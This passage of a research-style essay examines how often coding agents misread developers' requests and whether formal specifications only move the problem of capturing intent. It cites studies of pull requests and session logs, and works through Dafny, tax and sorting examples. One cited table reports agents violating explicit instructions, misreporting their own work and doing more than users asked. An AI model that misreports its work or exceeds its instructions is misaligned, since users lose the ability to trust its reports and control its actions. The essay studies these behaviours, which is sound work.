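These rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes. Ehsani and colleagues count those still open as not merged. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, and reports a rate of 68% for Copilot.

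*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 closed pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same people submitted to the same projects without the agent. Since about 9% of the pull requests made without the agent were also rejected, misreading by an agent can't be the only common cause of rejection.

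Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests to find the main reason for each. They could still access 562.

| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request did the same work | 142 | 25% |
| Automated checks or tests failed | 99 | 18% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect implementation | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 | 3% |
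| Only setup or trial content | 13 | 2% |
| Agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions | 9 | 2% |
| Description misunderstood the task | 7 | 1% |
| Licence problem or wrong branch | 6 | 1% |

Unwanted features, ignored instructions and misunderstood tasks together account for 40 cases, or 7%. Some incorrect implementations solved the wrong problem, and counting all incorrect implementations raises the share to just over 10%. Excluding unreviewed pull requests raises the two shares to 12% and 18%.

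Even these figures are a poor measure of misreading. Maintainers may reject a feature they don't want even though the agent built it exactly as its user asked. The "unwanted" group also includes a change that a maintainer called too old and another that was too large to review. Some misreadings may be hidden in the larger groups, because a user who sees that an agent has misread the request may abandon the attempt, or run the agent again and close the first attempt as a duplicate.

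In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 59 of the 92 rejected pull requests had no explanation. Another 11 were closed because someone had chosen a different solution, and only two because the change wasn't worth making.

Developers often revise pull requests before merging them, and these revisions can also show that an agent misread a request. Projects merged 55% of Claude Code's accepted pull requests without revision, compared with 58.5% of the human ones. Among those that needed revision, 48% received bug fixes, 29% documentation changes, 27% restructuring and 23% style changes, with some receiving several kinds. Changes to documentation, structure and style mostly leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so they provide little evidence that the agent misread what the program should do.

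A more basic problem is that researchers often can't see the original request. AIDev's 4,923 links between pull requests and issues cover at most 15% of the 33,596 pull requests. For the rest, researchers have to infer the request from the agent's description, which may contain the same misreading as the code.

### What users object to during a session

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched logs of 20,574 agent sessions, including the users' prompts, for episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 found and classified 16,118 episodes, each of which could have more than one problem. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

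| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% |
| Did more than the user asked | 10% |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the request left out something important. One user asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls.

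The 27% is probably a better guide to misreading than the reasons for closing pull requests, because the person objecting also made the request. However, Tang and colleagues could not see when users silently undid a change or corrected the code by hand. Users are more likely to fix small bugs this way than to let an agent keep violating their instructions. If they also tend to complain about misreadings, 27% is too high an estimate of misreading's share of all rejected work.

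Baumann and colleagues measured what happened to the agents' code in SWE-chat, a dataset that Tang and colleagues also used in part. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59% survived into the users' commits, and users deleted or left out about 30%. The agents or the users rewrote the rest. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. The true survival rate is probably lower, because the dataset misses sessions in which users abandoned all the agent's work.

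The reason for a deletion is harder to establish. Baumann and colleagues' category of "corrections" covers both repeating the original requirement and deciding to do something else. Users changed their overall goal in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. The model that sorted users' objections into types matched the human labels on only 67 of 100 prompts.

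Rejected plans may be better evidence of misread requests than rejected code. Some agents present a plan before they change anything, and in SWE-chat this step made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. There is no code yet, so a bug can't be the reason for the interruption. The user may still dislike the proposed method or have changed their mind.

*AgentLogs* (2026) could help separate these causes. It combines the developer's request, the agent's steps and the outcome for hundreds of thousands of sessions, nearly all with Copilot's cloud agent.

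### Turning an edit into a test

In the survey by Liang, Yang and Myers, 62% of developers often modified generated code directly, while 40% often changed the input to the model instead. Many wanted the tool to learn from such corrections, and one preferred supplying the correct code to having to "explain in natural language". An edit can indeed be turned into a statement that a machine can check. Suppose the model writes this for "the top three scores":

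```python
def top_three(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The program puts the highest scores first and keeps three. The developer replaces `scores` in the second line with `set(scores)`, which removes repeated values. A tool could then do the following, using steps familiar from ClarifyGPT and TiCoder:

1. Keep the function as it was before and after the edit.
2. Run both versions on the same inputs until their outputs differ, which makes that input a distinguishing input.
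3. Propose the new output as a test.
4. Ask the developer to confirm it, and keep the test if they do.

The table compares this edit with a change of style, in which the developer replaces the second line with `return heapq.nlargest(3, scores)` to do the same task with a library function.

| Input | Original | With `set` | With `heapq.nlargest` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [70,90,85,60] | [90,85,70] | [90,85,70] | [90,85,70] |
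| [90,90,85,70] | [90,90,85] | [90,85,70] | [90,90,85] |
| [90,90,85] | [90,90,85] | [90,85] | [90,90,85] |
| [] | [] | [] | [] |

For the `set` edit, the tool could ask whether `top_three([90,90,85,70])` should return [90,85,70]. If the developer agrees, this example becomes a test, and any later program that counts the 90 twice will fail it. The style edit doesn't lead to a question like this because it gives the same output as the original for every list of scores.

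Confirmation is necessary because the developer may have made a mistake or overlooked a consequence. After the edit, `top_three` returns only two scores for [90,90,85]. The developer may want that or may not have considered it, so this input should be asked about separately.

The test records what the developer wants, but not why the first version was wrong. If the model had left out `reverse=True`, the code would have returned the three lowest scores. Adding the argument would also produce a distinguishing input, even though the mistake was in the code and the model might have interpreted the request correctly.

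The search can also miss a real difference. The original and the `set` version differ only if there is a tie among the top three scores. With lists of five random scores from 0 to 999, this happens about once in 200 lists, so a search of 100 lists would find nothing about 60% of the time. Repeating an item in each list, as ClarifyGPT does, makes such ties much more common.

Some edits that look stylistic keep a function's output the same but change its side effects. If the developer writes `scores.sort(reverse=True)` and then returns `scores[:3]`, the output is the same as before, but the function now reorders the caller's own list, which another part of the program might need in its original order. The tool therefore has to compare the inputs after each run as well as the outputs. Running the two versions side by side may be difficult when an edit spans several files or depends on a database.

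### Learning lasting preferences

An edit that produces no test can still reveal a habit, such as a preference for short functions. PRELUDE, a framework introduced by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tries to learn such habits so that users have less to edit next time. They tested it on summaries and emails, not code. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

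1. Given a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. A language model combines these preferences into one description.
3. The model writes the text with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the text.
5. If the edits are substantial, the model infers a preference that would explain them. If there are few or none, CIPHER assumes that the description it used was right.
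6. CIPHER stores the preference with a numerical representation of the document, but does not store the edits themselves.

GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document. The table shows the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) inserted, deleted or replaced across 200 documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
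| One preference for all documents, updated each time | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The version of CIPHER that did best on summaries reduced editing by just under a third for summaries and by 68% for emails. A different version did best on emails, where it reduced editing by 73%.

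Applying one learned preference to everything made summaries worse than learning no preferences. The same could easily happen with code, since a developer who wants repeated scores removed from a ranking will probably want to keep them when calculating an average. A confirmed test avoids this problem because it applies only to the function it tests.

The simulated user also checked every text against its preference. Real users may leave a text unedited because they haven't read it, and CIPHER would then store a wrong preference as correct. In a test, three people left 60% of CIPHER's texts unedited, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER learns what people themselves want.

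*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) learns from texts that users wrote, and criticises PRELUDE for relying on a yes/no judgement of whether the user is satisfied. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) retrains the model on edits instead of describing preferences in a prompt. No single way of learning from edits was always best, but a combination worked best in two areas.

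*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) turned developers' past sessions into written instructions for coding agents and replayed real sessions with a model acting as the developer. Instructions for a type of task helped more overall than instructions for a particular person, but personal instructions became more useful when a developer had shown a preference often and was working on closely related tasks. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Copilot's developers are starting with simpler preferences by adding settings for how often suggestions appear and how large they are.

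### How much one reaction reveals

Bayes' rule shows how far a single rejection should change the estimated chance of a misreading. Suppose a model misreads 10% of requests. A developer who reads the result rejects it 80% of the time if the model misread the request, and 20% of the time otherwise, because of bugs, style or duplicate work. These rates are invented. After a rejection, the chance of a misreading is

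(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The rejection triples the chance of a misreading, but another cause is still more than twice as likely.

If the developer keeps the code, the conclusion depends on how often they read it. The table is based on the assumption that they keep everything they don't read.

| Share of programs the developer reads | Chance of a misreading after a rejection | Chance of a misreading if the developer keeps the code |
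|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 2.7% |
| Half | 31% | 6.9% |
| One in five | 31% | 8.9% |

Keeping the code is good evidence that the model understood the request if the developer reads every program, but it barely changes the original 10% if the developer reads only one in five. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code when the agent wrote virtually all of it, compared with 56% when users and the agent both wrote code. They note that users may have kept more because they checked it less, not because it was better.

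Rejections are weaker evidence of a misread request when people also reject things they haven't read, as they do with suggestions that appear while they type. Suppose 10% of suggestions are based on a misreading, and a programmer rejects 90% of those and 60% of the others. The overall rejection rate is then 63%, close to the 66% in the study by Mozannar and colleagues, and one rejection raises the chance of a misreading only from 10% to 14%.

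A user's comment can be much stronger evidence than a single rejection. Suppose users write something like "I meant three different scores" after 40% of misreadings. They also write it after 2% of other results, perhaps because they have just thought of the requirement. Such a comment then raises the chance of a misreading from 10% to 69%. Two rejections in a row would raise it to 64% at the rates in the first example, but only if they were independent. They may not be, because a developer who is short of time may reject both programs for that reason.

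A system could use these estimates to decide when to ask a question. In the earlier example, where a question takes 3 minutes and a mistake wastes 30, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above 10%. For a rejected program, the estimated chance is 31%, well above that threshold. A rejected one-line suggestion usually wastes only a few seconds, so a 3-minute question about it would take longer than the mistake even if a misreading were certain.

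## Whether a formal specification only moves the problem of capturing intent

A formal specification does not remove the need for a person to decide what a program should do, because someone still has to judge whether the specification is right. Critics have used this to argue that specifying a program achieves nothing:

1. A proof shows that a program meets its specification.
2. The user's intent is in neither of them.
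3. Someone therefore has to judge informally whether the specification matches the intent.
4. Without a specification, someone would have to judge informally whether the program matches the intent.
5. The specification has therefore only replaced one informal judgement with another, and the user has gained nothing.

The premises are hard to dispute, since a proof can't start from unwritten intent. But the conclusion that a specification merely moves the problem follows only if the specification is as hard to judge as the program, which varies from task to task.

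### Where the argument comes from

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, note briefly that because requirements are informal and programs are formal, at least one step between them must be informal. They don't object to verification on this ground and only wonder how its supporters account for the step. Their main argument is that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it and using the result, and that nobody will ever do this with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They predict that a verifier will never accept a real-life program.

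That prediction failed. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that a colleague complained of the 1979 paper's "polemical overreach" when an editor chose it for a collection of classics. Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof, but better provers do not remove the informal step.

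Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, are compatible, so computer scientists should call it "relative consistency". If the two conflict, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Both also depend on a simplified model of the world, which the proof doesn't test. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, and Smith sees no reason to believe that writing a formal specification would have made them do so.

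Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objects instead that no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave. A proof can apply to an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that verification researchers had never promised such a guarantee. Fetzer answered that C.A.R. Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, had in effect promised it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. The dispute narrowed quickly, with Fetzer (1990), in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, accepting proofs as one method among several. Charlie Martin, one of his opponents, agreed and added, on the question of intent,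 that formal methods usually give little insight into whether a specification is appropriate.

The latest version of this argument concerns documents that programmers write for coding agents. Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) examines Symphony, an OpenAI project that is supposed to be rebuildable in any programming language from its specification. The specification lists database fields, gives formulas for retry delays and includes whole algorithms in pseudocode. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably must turn into code or something very like it. If this were true of all specifications, judging one would always take about as much work as judging the program.

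### Sorting, tax rules and a settings page

Sorting is a clear counterexample. The result must be in order and must contain the same elements as the original list. In Dafny, this takes two lines:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
ensures multiset(result) == multiset(numbers)
```

These lines are a complete specification for any program that sorts numbers, however long it is. Here is one such program in Python, with an error:

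```python
def merge_sort(numbers):
    if len(numbers) < 2:
        return numbers
    middle = len(numbers) // 2
    a, b = merge_sort(numbers[:middle]), merge_sort(numbers[middle:])
    result = []
    while a and b:
        result.append(a.pop(0) if a[0] <= b[0] else b.pop(0))
    return result
```

The program sorts each half of the list, then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. When one half runs out, the program drops the rest of the other. The last line should be `return result + a + b`. For [4,1,3,2] the program returns [1], which is in order but missing three numbers. A Dafny version of this program would fail the proof because of the second `ensures` line, and the person who approved that line didn't need to know how merging works.

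The two lines can be wrong too. Without the second, the specification accepts [1]. With `set` instead of `multiset`, it accepts [1,2] as the sorted version of [2,1,2]. But there is less to check than in the program, and the same two lines work for every later program that sorts numbers. In the message *Fetzer*, Crocker (2019), a developer of verification tools, claims more generally that a specification contains fewer errors than a program because it is, "or should be", much shorter.

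Tax rules are different. Suppose income up to 10,000 euros is free of tax, the next 30,000 is taxed at 20%, and the rest at 40%:

```python
def tax(income):
    if income <= 10_000:
        return 0
    if income <= 40_000:
        return 0.20 * (income - 10_000)
    return 6_000 + 0.40 * (income - 40_000)
```

A complete specification of a tax program would need the same thresholds and rates as the program. Whoever checks it has to compare each number with the tax law, as they would when checking the program. De Millo and colleagues cite the French national railway, whose payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for travelling uphill and another for downhill. No short formula can replace such a list if the rates follow no common rule.

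User interfaces are at least as hard to specify. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that interfaces and error messages make up more than half of the code in any real production system. An exact specification of a settings page would have to fix the position, wording and behaviour of every control, as the page's code already does, and reading either would take longer than looking at the page.

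Symphony falls in between. Its specification is one sixth the size of the program OpenAI published with it, so even this example is shorter than the code. But when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from the specification in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on the simple task of creating an empty repository. The specification may have been short partly because it left things out. Gonzalez also points to YAML, a format for settings files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a set of tests, but most programs that read YAML do not fully conform to it. YAML is weaker evidence about formal specifications, since its specification is written in prose.

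Much of Symphony's length comes from describing how the program should work. Smith's example of a specification that avoids this requires a milk-delivery system to visit each store once and drive the shortest possible total distance. The program has to find the route, which is much harder than stating the requirement, but the requirement remains one sentence however many stores there are.

On the forum Lobsters, one commenter on Gonzalez's essay made the similar point that checking whether a number is prime is easier than generating a prime. Another objected that checking one number is not the same as checking that an algorithm always produces primes, which may be no easier than writing the algorithm. Both are right, but about different tasks. If a verifier and a model handle the proof about the algorithm, the user only has to judge the statement that every output should be prime.

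### Forbidding only the worst outcomes

A specification does not have to be complete to be useful. For the tax program, a team could require that one more euro of income never lowers the tax and never raises it by more than a euro:

0 ≤ tax(*x* + 1) − tax(*x*) ≤ 1, for every income *x* from 0 upwards.

This remains one line even if the law has hundreds of tax bands. If someone types 600 instead of 6,000 in the last line of the program, the tax falls from 6,000 euros on an income of 40,000 to 600.40 euros on an income of 40,001, which violates the condition. But a program that charges 45% instead of 40% in the top band satisfies it. The condition may also be wrong, because some tax systems do have thresholds at which a small rise in income costs more than it brings in, and the team would have to find out whether theirs does.

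Paulson (2025) argues in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that, contrary to a common belief, people can learn from verification before the whole proof succeeds. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019) describes proofs about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and reports that users in practice weigh the effort of specifying each property against its benefit. One of Bugrara's proofs covers only inputs of up to 65,536 bytes, because working out the exact limit would have taken longer and it was unclear whether that was worth the effort.

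A specification can forbid the worst outcome only if someone knows how it could happen. In the 1990 discussion with Fetzer, the computer scientist Ralph Johnson proposed a partial specification for the Therac-25, a medical machine that had killed several patients. A single routine would switch on the beam and never allow more than a fixed amount of power, whatever the operator typed. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, replied that Johnson had the facts wrong. The machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced the amount reaching the patient. Johnson's condition could therefore have been true throughout the accident. A condition that allows full power only when the filter is in place would be just as short, but nobody could have written it without knowing how the machine worked.

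### Describing the same behaviour twice

Even a specification as long as the program can expose errors if its author did not copy them from the program. De Millo and colleagues say that verification has value only under this condition. They doubt that real projects meet it, because people change the program after reading the specification and change the specification after watching the program fail.

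As a rough calculation, suppose a model misreads 10 of every 100 requests when it writes code, and someone else independently misreads 10 when writing the specifications. Both will misread about one request. In about 18 other cases only one of them will, so the proof should fail and someone can look into the conflict. At most about one wrong program in 100 then goes unnoticed, instead of 10. If the same model writes both the code and the specifications and always reads a request the same way, the verifier reports no conflicts and all 10 wrong programs go unnoticed.

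Independence also creates work, because someone has to settle the 18 conflicts, and the program was right in nine of them. The effort is probably worthwhile for tax rules, since two people who separately copy 3,000 rates from a table are unlikely to mistype the same one.

### Decisions that formalizing brings out

Smith calls the word "correctness" misleading but acknowledges that trying to prove a program correct often uncovers errors, because it forces people to state the model on which the program and the specification rest. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, recommends writing specifications for much the same reason. His article *Who Builds a House without Drawing Blueprints?* compares specifications to an architect's plans, because writing one makes people think about the problem before they think about the code.

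Tolmach and Klaus illustrate this with a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations must run without interruption. Someone who asks for "a queue" is unlikely to mention the last two. In an example from Eisele's *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (2026), an inventory program was supposed to let customers reserve items. A tool that explores possible sequences of events in a TLA+ description found one in which two callers both reserved the last item.

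When a model formalizes a user's intent, it also makes the decisions that formalizing requires, and the user may never learn that there was anything to decide. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a model a false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, which the statement did not require. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the assumption was impossible and Lean could prove the false statement.

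Other results they cite suggest such problems are common. An agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, and 89.5% of its statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When asked to describe Etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. Its description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formalizing therefore helps capture intent only if the user sees the decisions, for example as questions or as outputs to choose between.

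### Properties that outlive the code

People have to review a program again after each change, but they have to review a specification again only when the requirement changes. A specification can also apply to programs that don't exist yet. In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) published a library that contains no code, only a description and tests for five functions that convert between times and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Breunig reports working versions in seven programming languages, including Python, Rust and Bash. This is a much better result than Gonzalez had with Symphony, but the functions are small and a few examples show clearly what each should return.

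De Millo and colleagues expected this benefit to be limited to such cases. The specification of a standard algorithm can stay the same for centuries, whereas specifications for real systems change daily or even hourly. If a requirement changes and only some of the documents are updated, the others still describe the old decision. In another of Eisele's examples, a rule for shopping carts changed from 30 to 90 days in the design document. The tests and the code still used 30 days, so every test passed. Each test still had the correct label linking it to its requirement.

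A formal specification would have helped only if someone had updated it. A verifier would have rejected the old code if the specification had required 90 days, but if it had still required 30, the proof would have remained valid, just as the tests continued to pass. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) explains that better tools can't solve this on their own, because whether a specification serves its purpose is separate from whether the program meets it, and usually depends on something outside the software. Here it depended on what the shop wanted for its carts, and no verifier could have worked out from the code that this had changed.

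### Where verified systems still fail

If a formal specification only moved the problem of capturing intent, verified systems should fail about as often as unverified ones, but for different reasons. There are no good figures for how often verified systems fail, but there is some evidence of where their faults are.

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what remains to be tested in a system with such a complete proof. Klein listed code that the proof assumes to be right, versions of the system that the proof does not cover, speed, and how well seL4 works with other software. Klein also listed testing whether the functions that verified code offers to other programs are the ones people intended. Klein mentioned a study of C compilers in which researchers found bugs only in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler. Paulson concludes that people do not discover bugs in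 verified code.

The claim that a formal specification only moves the problem is partly true by definition. If verified code does the wrong thing because the specification requires it, people will call it an error in the specification. Symbolic Software found two such errors in the encryption software. The bugs that testing found in lean-zip were also outside what its proof covered.

The evidence supports the critics' point that faults remain where a person's judgement or an untested assumption connects the proof to the world, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing has been gained. Testers of seL4 can largely ignore ordinary programming errors in the verified code and concentrate on the items in Klein's list. Johnson similarly argued in 1990 that specifications need testing more than anything else.

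However, seL4 and CompCert are favourable cases. A compiler's requirement is unusually clear, because the translated program has to behave like the original. For seL4, Tolmach and Klaus note that experts worked on the specification for years before the proofs had any value. A company that asks a model to specify its billing rules by the end of the day has neither such a clear requirement nor years of expert work on the specification.

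### When the user hasn't decided yet

The argument that a specification only moves the problem assumes that the user already has an intent, which the specification captures well or badly. Smith's own example shows that this is not always so. A program has to split a number C into two factors, and the specification requires that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, but the user expected 2 and 7 and had forgotten to exclude 1. Once the user excludes 1, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith treats this as another failure to capture the intention, but a user who had never thought about negative numbers may have had no intention about them.

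Lahiri gives a similar example, in which a user asks TiCoder for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder proposes that [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user rejects this, which shows that the result should contain each shared element only once. Some users will have known this from the start, while others will decide when they see the question. Those who decide then had no earlier intent about duplicates for a specification to misrepresent, and the question helped to create it.

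In such cases, a better measure of success is whether the user still agrees with the decision later, when the program runs on real data. Someone who chose [2] might regret it when comparing two invoices on which the same item correctly appears twice. How a system asks can also influence the decision. Participants in the TiCoder study may have accepted a proposed output because it looked plausible, and a user with no settled view is probably even easier to lead. Showing [2] and [2,2] side by side would be safer.

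A complete specification is therefore a poor place to start for someone who doesn't yet know what they want, as *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* argues. Gonzalez similarly warns that a coding agent cannot make up for confused thinking in the document it receives. But the agent can show the author what each reading of the document would lead to. Lamport's comparison with architecture fits this approach, because a drawing lets clients see that they want a bigger kitchen while moving a wall is still cheap.

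### When moving the problem is a gain

Bugrara states the premise on which verification depends: a formal specification is much easier to understand than the program, and it is easier to be convinced that the specification is right. If the specification is longer or harder to read than the program, its usefulness is unclear.

The condition can be put more exactly. Let *t* be the minutes a person needs to judge the program and *e* the chance that a serious fault remains afterwards. Let *s* be the minutes needed to write and judge the specification and obtain the proof, and *f* the chance that a serious fault remains after that. If such a fault costs *R* minutes, the specification is worthwhile when

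*s* + *f* × *R* < *t* + *e* × *R*.

The values in the table are invented. The last column shows how much a fault has to cost before the specification pays for itself.

| Task | *t* | *e* | *s* | *f* | Worthwhile if *R* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, someone reads the code | 20 | 10% | 7 | 2% | any value |
| Sorting, nobody reads the code | 0 | 20% | 7 | 2% | above 39 minutes |
| Tax rules, someone reads the code | 30 | 10% | 40 | 8% | above 500 minutes |
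| Tax rules, nobody reads the code | 0 | 20% | 40 | 8% | above 333 minutes |

For sorting, using a specification takes less time than reading the code and leaves fewer faults. For tax rules, it takes longer than reading the code and is only slightly more reliable, so it makes sense for a national payroll but not for one person's spreadsheet. When nobody would have read the code, a specification can't save reading time, but there are more faults for it to prevent.

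All the rows are based on the assumption that people overlook fewer faults when they check the specification than when they check the code. The TiCoder study supports this for tests, but the survey by Kaufman and colleagues gives less reason to expect it of postconditions. If *f* is larger than *e*, a specification can still be worthwhile for the time it may save when a program's faults do little harm, but it makes matters worse when they do serious harm.
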